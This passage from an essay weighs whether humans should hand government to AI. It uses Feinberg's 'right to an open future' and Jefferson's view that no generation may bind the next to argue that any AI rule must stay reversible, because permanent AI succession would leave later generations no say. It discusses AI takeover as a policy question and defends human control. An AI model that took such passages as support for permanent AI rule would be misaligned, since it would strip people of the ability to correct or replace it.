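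Parents make decisions for children who cannot yet consent, but their power has limits. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, which means adults should protect the choices that children will be able to make once they grow up. A parent may approve an urgent operation on a baby, but if a permanent operation can wait, the parent should usually let the child decide when they are old enough. Succession looks more like the operation that can wait, unless humans are about to destroy themselves without it.

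Waiting also affects people who have no say. If the panel is right, some people born during the delay will suffer from wars or diseases that AI rulers would have prevented, and they might reasonably resent their ancestors' caution. But as long as humans survive, they can still vote for AI rule later, whereas people born under AI rule could not vote to end it.

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation could bind the next. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he used mortality tables to calculate that laws and constitutions should expire after 19 years. An AI government could meet this standard if humans kept the means to replace it, so that each generation could decide for itself. A permanent succession by AI could never meet it, however long people waited before agreeing to it, because later generations would have no say.
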